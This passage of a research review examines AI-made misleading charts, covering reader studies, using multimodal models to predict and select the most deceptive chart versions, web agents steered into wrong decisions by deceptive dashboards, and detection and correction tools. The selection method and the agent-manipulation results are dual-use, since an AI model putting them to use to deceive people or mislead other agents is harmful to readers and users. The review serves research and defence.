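More importantly, the students had to say where each image came from, not whether they believed it. These are different outcomes, because whether an image is synthetic doesn't determine whether its figures are true. Suppose 100 people see a dashboard with invented sales figures, and 60 of them recognise it as AI-made. Half of those 60 believe the figures anyway, because they assume that a company used AI to present its real results. Of the 40 who think the image is real, 30 believe the figures. The dashboard has misled 60 people, although only 40 failed to recognise it as AI-made.

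The error could also go the other way, because a dashboard that nobody recognised as synthetic might mislead very few readers if most of them doubted any sales figures from an unknown company. The 63% therefore can't serve as a rate of deception. Yang and colleagues say they did not test whether ordinary users find the images credible.

### Distortions that nobody has tested on readers

No published experiment appears to have measured how often infographics from image models mislead people. ChartAttack included three charts with shapes out of scale, but these were distorted on request and are too few to give a separate rate. Charts with extra or missing items don't appear to have been tested.

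The biggest gap in the research is charts that accurately plot invented numbers. An experiment on them would need a real subject, because CALVI makes up every topic, so there are no true figures for readers to be wrong about. One group could see the invented chart and another a correct chart on the same subject, with both groups estimating the figures before and after. The difference between the groups would show how far the invented chart had moved people from the truth. Researchers would also need to give participants the correct figures before they left.

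Chatbots often add an explanation to a chart, and the combined effect of the two on readers is also untested. *Vibe Visualizing* found problems with ChatGPT's interpretation of 33 of the 178 charts. Some of its claims had no support in the chart, such as a comment on film budgets beside a bar chart that showed only returns on investment. Kong and colleagues' experiments with slanted titles are the closest evidence from charts made by people, but a title is a single line, while a chatbot can write several paragraphs and answer follow-up questions.

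Image models can also change what a scientific picture shows while making it more attractive. When Borkiewicz and colleagues asked experts about alterations to a 3D image, adding a feature scored 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 5 and changing a shape scored 1.40, even with a human designer. The experts could see each change because the image alternated between the original and the altered version. The public would see only the altered version, and it is unknown how many people would mistake an invented feature for a real one.

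## Mass production and the use of models to predict what misleads people

An AI system that can make one misleading chart can make thousands with little extra effort. Making more charts at lower cost could reach more people, but it can't by itself raise the share of readers that each chart misleads. That share could rise if the maker tried many versions and published the most effective, combined several techniques in one chart, or tailored charts to particular audiences.

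### More charts and cheaper charts

The number of times that misleading charts succeed depends on three things:

misled readings = charts × readers per chart × share of readers the chart misleads

A reading is one person looking at one chart. The table starts from an invented case of 100 charts with 1,000 readers each. The 16% is roughly the accuracy drop in the ChartAttack human study.

| Case | Charts | Readers per chart | Share misled | Misled readings |
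|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1,000 | 16% | 16,000 |
| More charts, more attention | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16% | 160,000 |
| More charts, same total attention | 1,000 | 100 | 16% | 16,000 |
| More effective charts | 100 | 1,000 | 24% | 24,000 |

Ten times as many misleading charts mislead readers ten times as often only if people also look at ten times as many of them. Otherwise, people see some of the new charts in place of existing ones. This does extra harm when the replaced charts were honest, but not when they were equally misleading.

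A person who sees more misleading charts is more likely to be misled by at least one. If each chart independently has a 16% chance of misleading them, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The real figure would be lower, because the same weak chart readers tend to make many of the errors. Exposure may also make people better at spotting the tricks, as practice did in Rho and colleagues' training study.

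Cheap production matters most when the audience is small. Suppose showing a chart costs $10 per 1,000 people, and the chart misleads 160 of every 1,000. The table shows the total cost per misled reader.

| Audience | Designer charges $40 per chart | Model costs 4 cents per chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 100,000 | 6.5 cents | 6.3 cents |

A designer's fee for drawing a misleading chart makes up most of the total cost when the audience is small, but hardly matters when it is large. A model could therefore make it worthwhile to produce a misleading chart about one school or one street, which nobody would have paid a designer to draw.

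Even before AI, misleading charts on widely covered subjects took almost no effort to produce. Many of the Covid charts that Lisnic and colleagues collected were reused screenshots, and anyone can crop an official chart in seconds to show only the dates that suit their argument.

It's unclear how much AI has added to the number of misleading charts. Bharti and colleagues cite reviews that judged a third of the charts in medical advertisements misleading, and about 30% of bar charts and 44% of pictorial charts in Korean newspapers' coverage of Covid. Those reviews date from 2003 and 2021, before chatbots could draw charts on request, so they describe charts made by people. A count of AI's contribution would have to establish which charts AI made and how many people saw each one.

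### Why selection needs a stand-in for readers

Making many versions of a chart helps a deceiver only if there is some way to tell which version works best. Suppose the versions mislead 20% of readers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a bell-shaped spread. If the maker ranks them with an imperfect predictor and publishes the top one, it will on average mislead

20% + *r* × *k* × 10 points

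Here *r* is the correlation between the predictor and the true rates. The value of *k* depends on the number of versions and is about 1.54 for ten versions and 2.51 for 100.

| Correlation of predictor with true rates | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 35% |
| 1 | 35% | 45% |

If a model can accurately predict which charts mislead people, producing many versions of a chart and picking the one it rates most misleading could increase how often readers are deceived more than most other tactics would. Producing more versions doesn't help when the model's predictions are no better than chance.

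The obvious way to predict whether a chart will mislead people is to test it on a panel of readers, but panels are expensive at this scale. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) built its collection of misleading charts from 139,095 candidates, each a distorted chart with a question. Its human participants earned €10 for answering 55 questions. At that rate, 24 answers per candidate would cost about €600,000, and 24 are too few to tell a good version from a slightly better one.

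A publisher could instead post several versions of a chart and count clicks, but clicks measure interest, not false belief. The other cheap option is to use a multimodal model in place of readers. The model can either predict how many people a chart will mislead or answer questions about the chart, in which case its mistakes serve as an estimate of readers' mistakes.

### Asking models to predict human errors

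CHARTOM, the benchmark built on the answers of Rho and colleagues' 68 students, tests how well models read charts and how well they predict which charts mislead people. For each of its 112 charts, a model answers the same question as the students. It also estimates what fraction of typical university students the chart will mislead and explains why. Bharti and colleagues compared these estimates with the share of students who had answered wrongly.

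The ten models tested were all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates were the most accurate, off by 0.24 on average, and Llama 3.2's were the least accurate, off by 0.46. These errors are large. Judging from the published averages for each type of chart, a model that answered 0.5 every time would have been off by about 0.3, and seven of the ten models did worse than that.

Most of the models gave nearly every chart a similar estimate. They overestimated student errors on charts that few students misread and underestimated them on charts that most students misread. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 0.35 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 0.37, so being good at general tasks did not make them good at this one.

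When choosing among versions of a chart, though, the order of the estimates matters more than their size. Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the students' error rates. In the example above, using estimates with that correlation to choose from only ten versions would raise the share of misled readers from 20% to 29%.

That probably overstates how well the model could pick the most misleading version of a single chart. CHARTOM mixes honest charts with 14 kinds of misleading ones, and average error rates for its groups of charts run from 2% to 92%. Telling a plain scatterplot from a line chart with a reversed axis is easier than telling which of ten reversed axes is the most deceptive. The students' error rates also include ordinary mistakes, such as typing imprecise estimates for honest charts, so a model could improve its score by identifying hard questions even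 if it couldn't identify deceptive charts.

### Using a model's own mistakes

The models' own mistakes on CHARTOM resembled the students' mistakes more closely than the models' predictions did. Bharti and colleagues ranked the 14 techniques by how much each raised the odds of an error, once for people and once for models. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.60, so people and models agreed on which technique was worse in about 80% of pairs.

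Reversed vertical axes and uneven time axes were among the designs that most misled both the models and the students. On those two designs, every model answered perfectly with the honest charts and failed with the misleading ones. A few students still answered correctly with the misleading charts. Compressed line charts and icons used in place of bars misled the models somewhat but barely affected the students.

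That is fairly encouraging for anyone hoping to replace human readers with a model, but ChartAttack's results are not. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues gave its charts to 19 models. Their accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 percentage points on charts from the collection that also supplied ChartAttack's worked examples, with drops for individual models ranging from 4.4 to 26.6 points. On charts from two other collections, accuracy fell by an average of 11.9 points.

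The models that read honest charts best usually lost the most accuracy on misleading ones. Some versions of an older model, LLaVA, got only 28% to 44% of the honest charts right and lost 4 to 10 percentage points, while models that got 80% to 86% right lost 22 to 27. A model that already misreads most honest charts has few correct answers to lose, so its small drop isn't evidence that it resists misleading charts.

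The models' average drop of 17.2 points is close to the 16.4-point drop among ChartAttack's human readers. But similar averages don't show that models and people make mistakes on the same charts, and using models to select misleading charts depends on that. For techniques that roughly match, the table compares the models' drops in the first collection with those of Rho and colleagues' students.

| Technique | Drop for 19 models (points) | Drop for students (points) |
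|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable stacking | 41.5 | Not tested |
| 3D effect | 30.6 | 37.7 (bars) |
| Reversed axis | 19.4 | 80.5 (vertical axis, line chart) |
| Logarithmic scale | 18.8 | 61.4 (scatterplot) |
| Shapes out of scale | 18.8 | Not tested |
| Unsuitable line chart | 9.0 | Not tested |
| Dual axes | 1.4 | 64.7 |
| Poor colours | −0.4 | Not tested |

Anyone who used these models to choose a misleading technique would pick stacking or 3D effects and reject dual axes, but dual axes deceived the students far more than 3D bars did. The two experiments used different charts and questions, so the mismatch may not be entirely due to differences between the students and the models. However, the models showed the same pattern on the other two collections, where 3D effects lowered their accuracy by 55 and 61 points and dual axes made almost no difference.

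Dual axes misled the models more often than the small net drop implies. The models switched to the wrong answer that ChartAttack had aimed for on 10.9% of the questions they had answered correctly with the honest chart. The net drop was only 1.4 points, which suggests that the dual-axis version helped them with other questions. It may have done so by spreading out a series that lay almost flat along the bottom of the honest chart.

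### Confusing charts and deceptive ones

ChartAttack's model specified the false answer that each chart was meant to produce. Only 29.5% of readers' new errors matched that answer in the first collection, and 11.3% and 19.6% did in the other two, so most of the lost accuracy came from other mistakes.

The 3D charts show this most clearly. On the two other collections, these charts lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, but only 4% to 5% of previously correct answers changed to the intended false one. The charts seem mostly to have been hard for the models to read.

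Someone trying to spread a particular false belief would gain little from a chart that readers can't make sense of. Some may scroll past it, and those who guess will not all guess the same thing. Ranking charts by how far they lower a model's accuracy could therefore favour cluttered charts over deceptive ones. Ranking them by how often a model gives the intended answer would suit a deceiver better, but people might not give the same answer as the model.

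Results also depend on the question. With a logarithmic scale, models lost 60 points on questions in the first collection that asked for a value, but 7.5 points on similar questions in another collection. Questions in the first often required estimating a value from the height of a bar or point, while many in the other could be answered by finding a label. A predictor would need information about what readers want from the chart as well as what it looks like.

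### How selection can flatter itself

The collection built by Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues shows how much selection can appear to increase the share of charts that mislead. A program with fixed rules distorted the charts, so mass-producing misleading charts doesn't require AI. Three AI models then answered questions about the honest and misleading versions. The researchers kept a candidate only if most of the models answered correctly with the honest chart and gave the same wrong answer with the misleading one. About 18% of candidates passed.

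| | Honest charts, % correct | Misleading charts, % correct | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 63.4 | 53.0 | 10.4 |
| Candidates that passed | 84.3 | 13.2 | 71.1 |

Selection appears to have made the charts seven times as effective at misleading, but the same three models were used both to select the charts and to produce the scores. The scores were bound to drop sharply because the filter removed the cases where the models had not been misled.

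The same thing can happen when a distortion has no effect. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with either version of a chart, for reasons unrelated to the distortion. It will be right on the honest version and wrong on the misleading one in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases. Anyone who kept only those cases would measure a 100-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

The filter probably did favor more misleading charts to some extent, since 3D charts lowered accuracy by 32 points before any filtering and passed more often than charts made with any other technique. To measure how much the filter helps find charts that mislead people, researchers would have to show human readers random samples of both the charts that passed and those that failed. The ChartAttack human study doesn't provide this comparison, because all the charts in its second phase came from questions that had passed.

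Truncated axes reliably make differences look bigger to people, but they had no overall effect on the three models, and only 5% of the truncated-axis candidates passed the filter. A deceiver who trusted this result would drop the technique. Dual axes lowered the same three models' accuracy by 13 points but lowered that of the later group of 19 models by 1.4 points, so one model's errors don't consistently predict even another model's.

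### Choosing and combining techniques

A model might also make a chart more misleading by choosing its distortions well. To test this, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues compared ChartAttack with a program that chose at random from the techniques that suited each chart, using the same number of techniques and the same drawing rules. ChartAttack's choices cut the accuracy of one model reading the charts, InternVL-3.5-14B, by 25.3 points, and random choices cut it by 22.7.

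The difference of 2.6 points is small compared with the effect of distorting the charts at all. It came mainly from truncated and overly wide axes, where the model had to set how far to move the ends of the scale. A 3D effect, a reversed axis or a logarithmic scale is either on or off, so both methods often produced identical charts. The model used for comparison was also modest, and a stronger one might do better.

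Combining techniques did not help in the one small test that Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues ran. The test used vertical bar charts and, again, a single model as the reader.

| Chart | Accuracy | Drop (points) | Correct answers that changed to the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 85.7% | | |
| Shapes out of scale | 65.1% | 20.6 | 13.0% |
| 3D effect | 55.6% | 30.2 | 11.1% |
| Both | 55.6% | 30.2 | 14.8% |

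The combination lowered accuracy by the same amount as the 3D effect alone. It produced the intended answer slightly more often (14.8% against 11.1%), but the percentages are consistent with a test of 63 charts, which would make the difference two charts. The generating model could choose from three combinations and picked this one every time.

Other pairs of techniques could behave differently. A truncated axis and a slanted title affect different parts of the reading process, so each might mislead readers whom the other doesn't. Some pairs could also cancel out. A dramatic 3D effect may make readers suspicious enough to check the scale and notice that it runs backwards.

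### Newer models make different mistakes

Models have become much better at reading ordinary charts, which changes how well they can stand in for people. Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, gave four models CALVI's 45 misleading items, ten times each.

| Reader | Ordinary chart test | CALVI's misleading items |
|---|---|---|
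| People | 65.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 43.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 21.8% |

Of the four models, Claude did best on ordinary charts but worst on misleading ones. The models and people also made different kinds of errors. When a chart showed raw counts but the question needed rates, three of the models always answered correctly, but only about 10% of people did. With reversed scales, about half of people answered correctly, but fewer than one in five of the models' answers were correct. Predictions based on those three models would therefore have classed the raw-count charts as harmless, although they misled most people.

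Tonglet and colleagues likewise found that models' accuracy on misleading charts fell, on average, to about the level of guessing. By June 2026, models had improved on ordinary charts. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash beat people on a rewritten version of the ordinary test, but all three were still poor at pointing out what was misleading in a chart.

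Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, came closer to measuring how large a difference looks to a model. They made 800 pairs of honest and misleading charts and asked ten models to rate trends or differences on a seven-step scale. The right rating came from the data, so they could calculate

deception score = error on the misleading chart − error on the honest chart

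Error is the number of steps between the model's rating and the correct rating, so a score of 2 means that the misleading chart moved ratings two steps further from the correct rating.

Reversed axes scored between 1.97 and 2.61 for eight of the models, but only 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Truncated axes scored almost zero for both Gemini models and at most 0.66 for the others. Stretching or squashing a chart affected the models very little, although a stretched line chart produced the largest exaggeration in Pandey, Rall and colleagues' 2015 experiment with people. That result came from a single pair of charts, so the contrast is only suggestive.

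A model that reads every axis label correctly is a poor substitute for someone who glances at a chart. As models get better at reading charts, they may therefore become less useful for finding out what misleads people, unless they also get better at predicting human errors that they would not make themselves. CHARTOM's prediction task would be a good test of this, but its published results cover only older models.

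### When the reader is an AI agent

The newest models tested on misleading charts still made many mistakes when they had to act on what they read. In October 2026, *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues) tested 13 models as web agents, which operate a browser for a user. Each agent looked at a dashboard, made a decision such as which region to prioritize, and submitted a form. The 140 tasks came in two versions that differed only in the chart.

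| Agent | Success with honest chart | Success with misleading chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 | 77.4% | 43.2% |

Of the 689 failures on tasks that the same agent had completed with the honest chart, 616 (89%) were the wrong decision that the misleading chart suggested. This is much higher than the 29.5% in the ChartAttack tests, partly because these tasks allowed fewer wrong answers. Each offered one right action, one that fitted the distortion and one irrelevant action, whereas a model answering ChartAttack's questions could type any number.

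The charts came mainly from collections of misleading designs, including *The Perils of Chart Deception* and *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), which has 3,026 questions covering 21 kinds of misleader. The 34-point drop therefore applies to charts chosen because they could mislead, not to those an agent would see in ordinary browsing.

AI agents that read charts for people could lead many of them to the same false conclusion from a single chart, an effect that producing more charts does not have. People vary widely in how well they read misleading charts, so a chart that fools one person may not fool the next. But many users of the same agent share one model, so if it misreads a chart for one user, it may misread it for most of them. Those users could act on the false conclusion without seeing the chart.

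### Fitting charts to audiences

A publisher could chart the same data differently for parents, investors and pensioners, distorting each chart to suit what its audience wants to know. The publisher would then need a separate predictive model for each audience to select the charts most likely to mislead it.

*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) examines one such method, telling a model to answer as a reader with low or high graph literacy. Panda expects this to work better for reasoning about a chart than for judging lengths, angles and areas, because a model doesn't see shapes the way people do. The model may correctly predict which tasks are harder for weak readers but not how much harder. Its mistakes as a weak reader may also be too tidy, because people who can't read a chart seldom write about how they misread it, so the model has little such text to learn from.

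Personas can also introduce stereotypes. A model asked to play someone with low graph literacy may imitate someone with little schooling, although Panda notes that graph literacy and schooling are only weakly related. A chart tailored to that imaginary reader might not suit the real audience.

Panda compares the personas with people on an ordinary chart-reading test and on ratings of how attractive charts look. Neither measures deception, so even a close match wouldn't show that a persona is misled by the same design tricks as the people it represents. Panda recommends the method for quick comparisons early in a design process, not for final evaluation. A deceiver choosing among draft charts needs little more than a quick comparison, and can tolerate more mistakes than a researcher estimating how many people a chart misleads.

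Tailoring misleading charts to their audience may do less to change opinions than to cause misreadings, because charts are less persuasive to people who strongly disagree with the message. AI-written policy messages have changed Americans' views, but those messages were text. To measure what a misleading chart adds, an experiment would need to give some people the text alone, others the text with an honest chart, and others the text with a misleading one. Comparing tailored charts with a single chart shown to everyone would show whether tailoring adds enough to justify the effort.

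## Warnings, corrections and automatic checks

A distorted chart misleads readers less when they also see an accurate version of it or notes that point out the distortion. Both require a person or a program to notice the fault first. Software can find many distorted axes, but it also flags many accurate charts and can't detect invented numbers from the chart alone.

### Corrections for truncated bar charts

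In January 2022, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues at Leiden University asked 441 US adults to rate the difference between two bars on a slider from "very small" (0) to "very big" (100). The charts showed real health data, and the two values always differed by 10% to 20%. Each person first rated four accurate and four truncated charts. The researchers then showed the truncated ones again with one of four corrections, assigned at random:

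- an accurate version of the chart
- a visual cue to help people read it
- a written cue to help people read it
- a written warning about possible deceit

Participants then rated new charts, half of them truncated, without corrections. A week later, 400 of the participants came back to rate the original charts and another new set.

Before any correction, people who saw truncated charts gave ratings 32 points higher than people who saw accurate charts of the same data. The table shows how much this gap shrank, averaged over the four methods.

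| Charts | When rated | Fall (points) | Share of the original 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same charts, with correction | Immediately | 12 | 38% |
| Same charts, without correction | A week later | 6 | 19% |
| New truncated charts | Immediately | 4 | 13% |
| New truncated charts | A week later | 4 | 13% |

The accurate version worked best while it was on the screen, perhaps because people could rate the accurate picture in front of them. A week later, the four methods worked about equally well.

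Participants were therefore only slightly less misled by new charts after the corrections, and the corrections may not have caused even that improvement. Every participant received one, so there was no untreated group for comparison, and the students in Rho and colleagues' training study improved through practice alone. Ratings of accurate charts also fell after the corrections, which suggests that people became more cautious about charts in general. The 4-point falls account for this because they compare truncated charts with accurate ones, but the 6-point fall does not.

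People may learn to spot deceptive charts better by making charts than by seeing corrections. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025), a review of research on chart reading, describes an experiment in which building charts was the most effective way to teach students this skill. People who have a chatbot make their charts don't get that practice.

Nobody appears to have tested these corrections on AI-made charts. They should work as well on a model's truncated bar chart as on a person's, because the bars look the same. But if correcting one chart does little to help a reader with the next, each misleading chart needs its own correction, which is difficult when a model can produce thousands.

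### Notes on deceptive line charts

In 2022, Fan and colleagues built a tool that checks line charts for truncated axes, reversed axes and distorted proportions. It marks the fault on the chart and draws a corrected version. *Systems and Methods for Annotating Line Charts in the Wild* (2023), a patent application apparently for the same tool, reports an experiment with 122 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

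Of these, 59 people saw 11 line charts with reversed axes and said whether each value had risen or fallen. Those without the tool answered 72.0% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 92.7% correctly and so made about three-quarters fewer errors.

The published odds ratio (with the tool versus without it) is 5.22. According to the patent application, this means that 83 people in 100 would avoid being deceived with the tool and only 17 without it, but those numbers contradict the application's own accuracy figures.

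The other 63 people rated changes on truncated line charts from 1 (slight) to 5 (drastic). The odds of giving a lower rating were 2.25 times as high with the tool as without it.

Each participant saw the same distortion 11 times, which gave those without the tool a chance to work it out. This may be why they got 72% right on reversed axes, while students in Rho and colleagues' study got 16.5%. Notes might prevent more errors among people who unexpectedly come across a single reversed axis. The experiment also included no undistorted charts, so it couldn't show whether the tool makes people distrust them.

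The tool also needed a person to mark reference points on the axes of every chart, and it read all the text correctly in only half of a sample of 20 charts. *ChartChecker* (Biselli, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to bar charts and to faults such as dual axes and uneven tick marks. The 15 people who tried its browser plug-in were broadly satisfied with it, but that doesn't show they misread fewer charts.

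According to *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026), such help works only if the viewer is already sceptical and trusts the help. The Leiden results suggest that this claim is too strong, because the corrections lowered ratings among people who had not asked for them. The claim is more convincing for tools that readers must open themselves, since someone who believes a chart has little reason to check it.

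### Rules for axes

The simplest automatic check examines a chart's specification, the code or settings that determine what a plotting program draws. If the specification sets a bar chart's axis to run from 40 to 60, a rule that bars must start at zero will flag it. Programs that apply such rules are called linters.

*Is this chart lying to me?* describes a linter that lists the label and position of every tick mark on an axis. If the numbers get smaller from bottom to top, the axis is reversed. If evenly spaced marks stand for unequal numbers of years, the intervals are uneven.

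Most charts online are images with no specification attached, so software has to recover the information from the pixels. It finds the text, works out which labels belong to which axis, and uses their positions to convert heights into values. If the label 40 is 100 pixels up the image and 60 is 300 pixels up, a bar that reaches 200 pixels stands for 50. The software can then rebuild the data table and redraw the chart. Tonglet and colleagues found that giving models a recovered table or a redrawn chart improved their accuracy on misleading charts by up to 19.6 percentage points. However, one misread label can make the whole table and the redrawn chart wrong.

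*Is this chart lying to me?* tested several methods on Misviz, a collection of 2,604 real charts, and on a larger set drawn with Matplotlib. About 70% of the real charts were misleading.

| Method | Charts | Misleading charts flagged | Flags that were correct | Misleading charts with every misleader named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, true axis data | Matplotlib | 52% | 99.7% | 51% |
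| Rules, axis read from image | Matplotlib | 50% | 98.7% | 48% |
| Rules, axis read from image | Real | 20% | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Matplotlib | 77% | 73% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Real | 94% | 85% | 54% |
| o3 | Real | 90% | 87% | 59% |

The rules missed about half of the misleading Matplotlib charts because they cover only six of the 12 misleaders in the collection. On real charts, they were right less often than random flagging, which would have been right about 70% of the time. The program that reads the axes was trained on Matplotlib charts and handled the variety of real charts poorly.

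These results are encouraging for AI-made charts drawn with code. When a chatbot writes a plotting program, often for Matplotlib, that program is a specification, and the chatbot's developer could apply the rules to it before the user sees the chart. Image models produce no specification, so a checker has only the picture to work from. In the one test reported, a simple instruction not to mislead did not prevent the generating model from making misleading charts.

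### Asking a model what is wrong

Multimodal models can check a chart without a specification. The usual method is to give the model a list of misleaders with definitions and ask which ones the chart contains.

GPT-4.1 detected 94% of the misleading charts in Misviz, but its published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 40% of the honest ones. The false-alarm rate for o3, another OpenAI model, was about 30%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a smaller model, flagged 96% of the misleading charts and more than three-quarters of the honest ones. It correctly named every misleader in only 5% of the misleading charts.

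In a manual review of 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts, 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting dual axes because a chart had two lines, and 10 came from misjudging the size of bars or slices. Size errors matter for checking infographics from image models, because the shapes may not match the numbers and a checker has to compare the two.

Das and Mueller (2025), in *MisVisFix*, report much better results. Their system prompts GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 to work step by step through all 74 issues in Lo and colleagues' inventory, then explains each problem and writes code for a corrected chart. In a test on 360 misleading charts and 90 sound ones, it found 98% of the issues, and 94% of the issues it reported were real. Without the structured instructions, the same models found 66% of the issues, and 72% of those they reported were real. The paper's headline claim is that the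 system identifies 96% of issues, but that figure is an F1 score, which combines the 98% and the 94%.

Even with these scores, the system could have raised many false alarms on sound charts. If each misleading chart had one issue, the system would have reported about 353 real issues and 23 false ones. If those 23 were all on different sound charts, it would have wrongly flagged a quarter of the sound charts. The misleading charts also came from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training, along with complaints about their faults.

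The corrections are less well tested than the detection. Five experts rated the usefulness of the suggested improvements at 8 out of 10, but Das and Mueller did not measure whether ordinary readers misread the corrected charts less often. A correction can also add an error, because the system redraws the chart from numbers it has read off the image. Users who have the original data can upload it to avoid this.

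Reasoning misleaders are harder to detect. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 of the Covid tweets that Lisnic and colleagues had labelled, half of them misleading. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) did best. In one version of the test, it flagged 86% of the misleading tweets but also about two-thirds of the others, so only 56% of its flags were correct. Gemma 3 flagged nearly every tweet.

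Some of these false alarms may be reasonable disagreements. Lisnic and colleagues looked for reasoning errors only in posts that made an argument, so a chart with missing context could count as honest if the person who posted it drew no conclusion. GPT-5.4 flagged 92% to 94% of 130 charts from a gallery of misleading visualisations, but the gallery has no honest charts, so this test couldn't measure false alarms.

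Blasilli and Angelini describe this test as unprompted, but they wrote in the instructions that the chart might be misleading and asked for a verdict. Mahbub and colleagues point out that people usually ask a model about a chart's content without suspecting deception. A model might therefore warn fewer people in ordinary use than these detection rates suggest.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem, including the three that Seto and colleagues tested in 2026.

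### What the scores mean for readers

Misleading charts are much rarer in ordinary browsing than in these tests, so a larger share of warnings would be wrong. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 charts and 12% break a design rule, as in the Covid tweets. A checker with GPT-4.1's error rates on Misviz would flag about 113 of the 120 faulty charts and about 350 of the 880 sound ones. About three out of four warnings would be false, and readers might soon ignore them.

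Combining these detection rates with the experiment on line-chart notes gives a rough idea of how much automatic warnings could help. In that experiment, readers made errors on 28.0% of questions without notes and 7.3% with them. The overall error rate on misleading charts would then be

error rate = share flagged × 7.3% + share missed × 28.0%

| Checker | Misleading charts flagged | Readers' error rate |
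|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Rules, axis read from image | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, but only half of readers heed the warning | 94% | 18% |

The estimates in the last two rows are optimistic because the notes in the experiment described the right fault, whereas GPT-4.1 named every misleader correctly in only 54% of the misleading charts. A warning about the wrong part of a misleading chart may not help. The calculation also leaves out any harm from false alarms, which neither experiment measured.

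### Watermarks for altered charts

People can also make an honest chart misleading by editing the image, for example by changing a number on the axis. *VizDefender* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that social media platforms add an invisible watermark to every chart when someone uploads it. A neural network hides a simple pattern, such as a checkerboard, in the fine detail of the image. The pattern survives ordinary file compression, but editing part of the chart damages it in that spot. To check a chart, the software extracts the pattern, compares it with the original and highlights any damage. A multimodal model then suggests what the editor changed and why.

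In a test on 100 charts that volunteers had altered by hand, VizDefender scored 0.73 for how closely the areas it highlighted overlapped with the altered areas, where 1 is a perfect match. A similar system designed for natural images scored 0.55. On unaltered charts, VizDefender wrongly highlighted only 0.07% of the image.

The watermark shows only whether an image has changed since the platform watermarked it, so it can't reveal that a chart was false from the start. If someone uploads an AI-made chart of invented sales figures, the platform will watermark it and later checks will find it unaltered. Readers who take "unaltered" to mean "true" may even trust the chart more.

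The same applies to someone who redraws an official chart with a truncated axis instead of editing the image. The redrawn chart is a new image and gets its own watermark when its maker uploads it.

### Which remedies catch which distortions

| Remedy | Design misleader | Reasoning misleader | False chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate version | Yes | Only if it adds the missing context | Only if the true numbers are known |
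| Rules for axes | Yes, if a rule covers the fault | No | No |
| Multimodal model | Often, with many false alarms | Sometimes, with many false alarms | Can catch labels that contradict shapes, but not consistent invented numbers |
| Watermark | Only if someone edits it in later | Only if someone edits it in later | Only if someone changes the numbers later |
| Comparison with source data | Not needed | Can reveal omitted data | Yes |

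Design checks would miss most of the misleading arguments that Lisnic and colleagues found, because most of the charts used in them broke no common design rule. A checker would have to read the claim as well as the chart and often find data that the chart leaves out.

Detecting that AI made an image is one possible shortcut for catching invented numbers, but it is unreliable. *SciFigDetect* (2026) found that programs trained to recognise AI-generated scientific figures did poorly on figures from a generator that was not in their training data. Even a perfect detector would flag AI-made charts of real data along with the false ones.

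A more direct check is to compare the plotted values with their source. This is practical when a chatbot has worked from a file the user supplied, because software can repeat the calculation. It is harder when the chart gives no source, or when the named source doesn't contain the values, as with some charts from AI research assistants.
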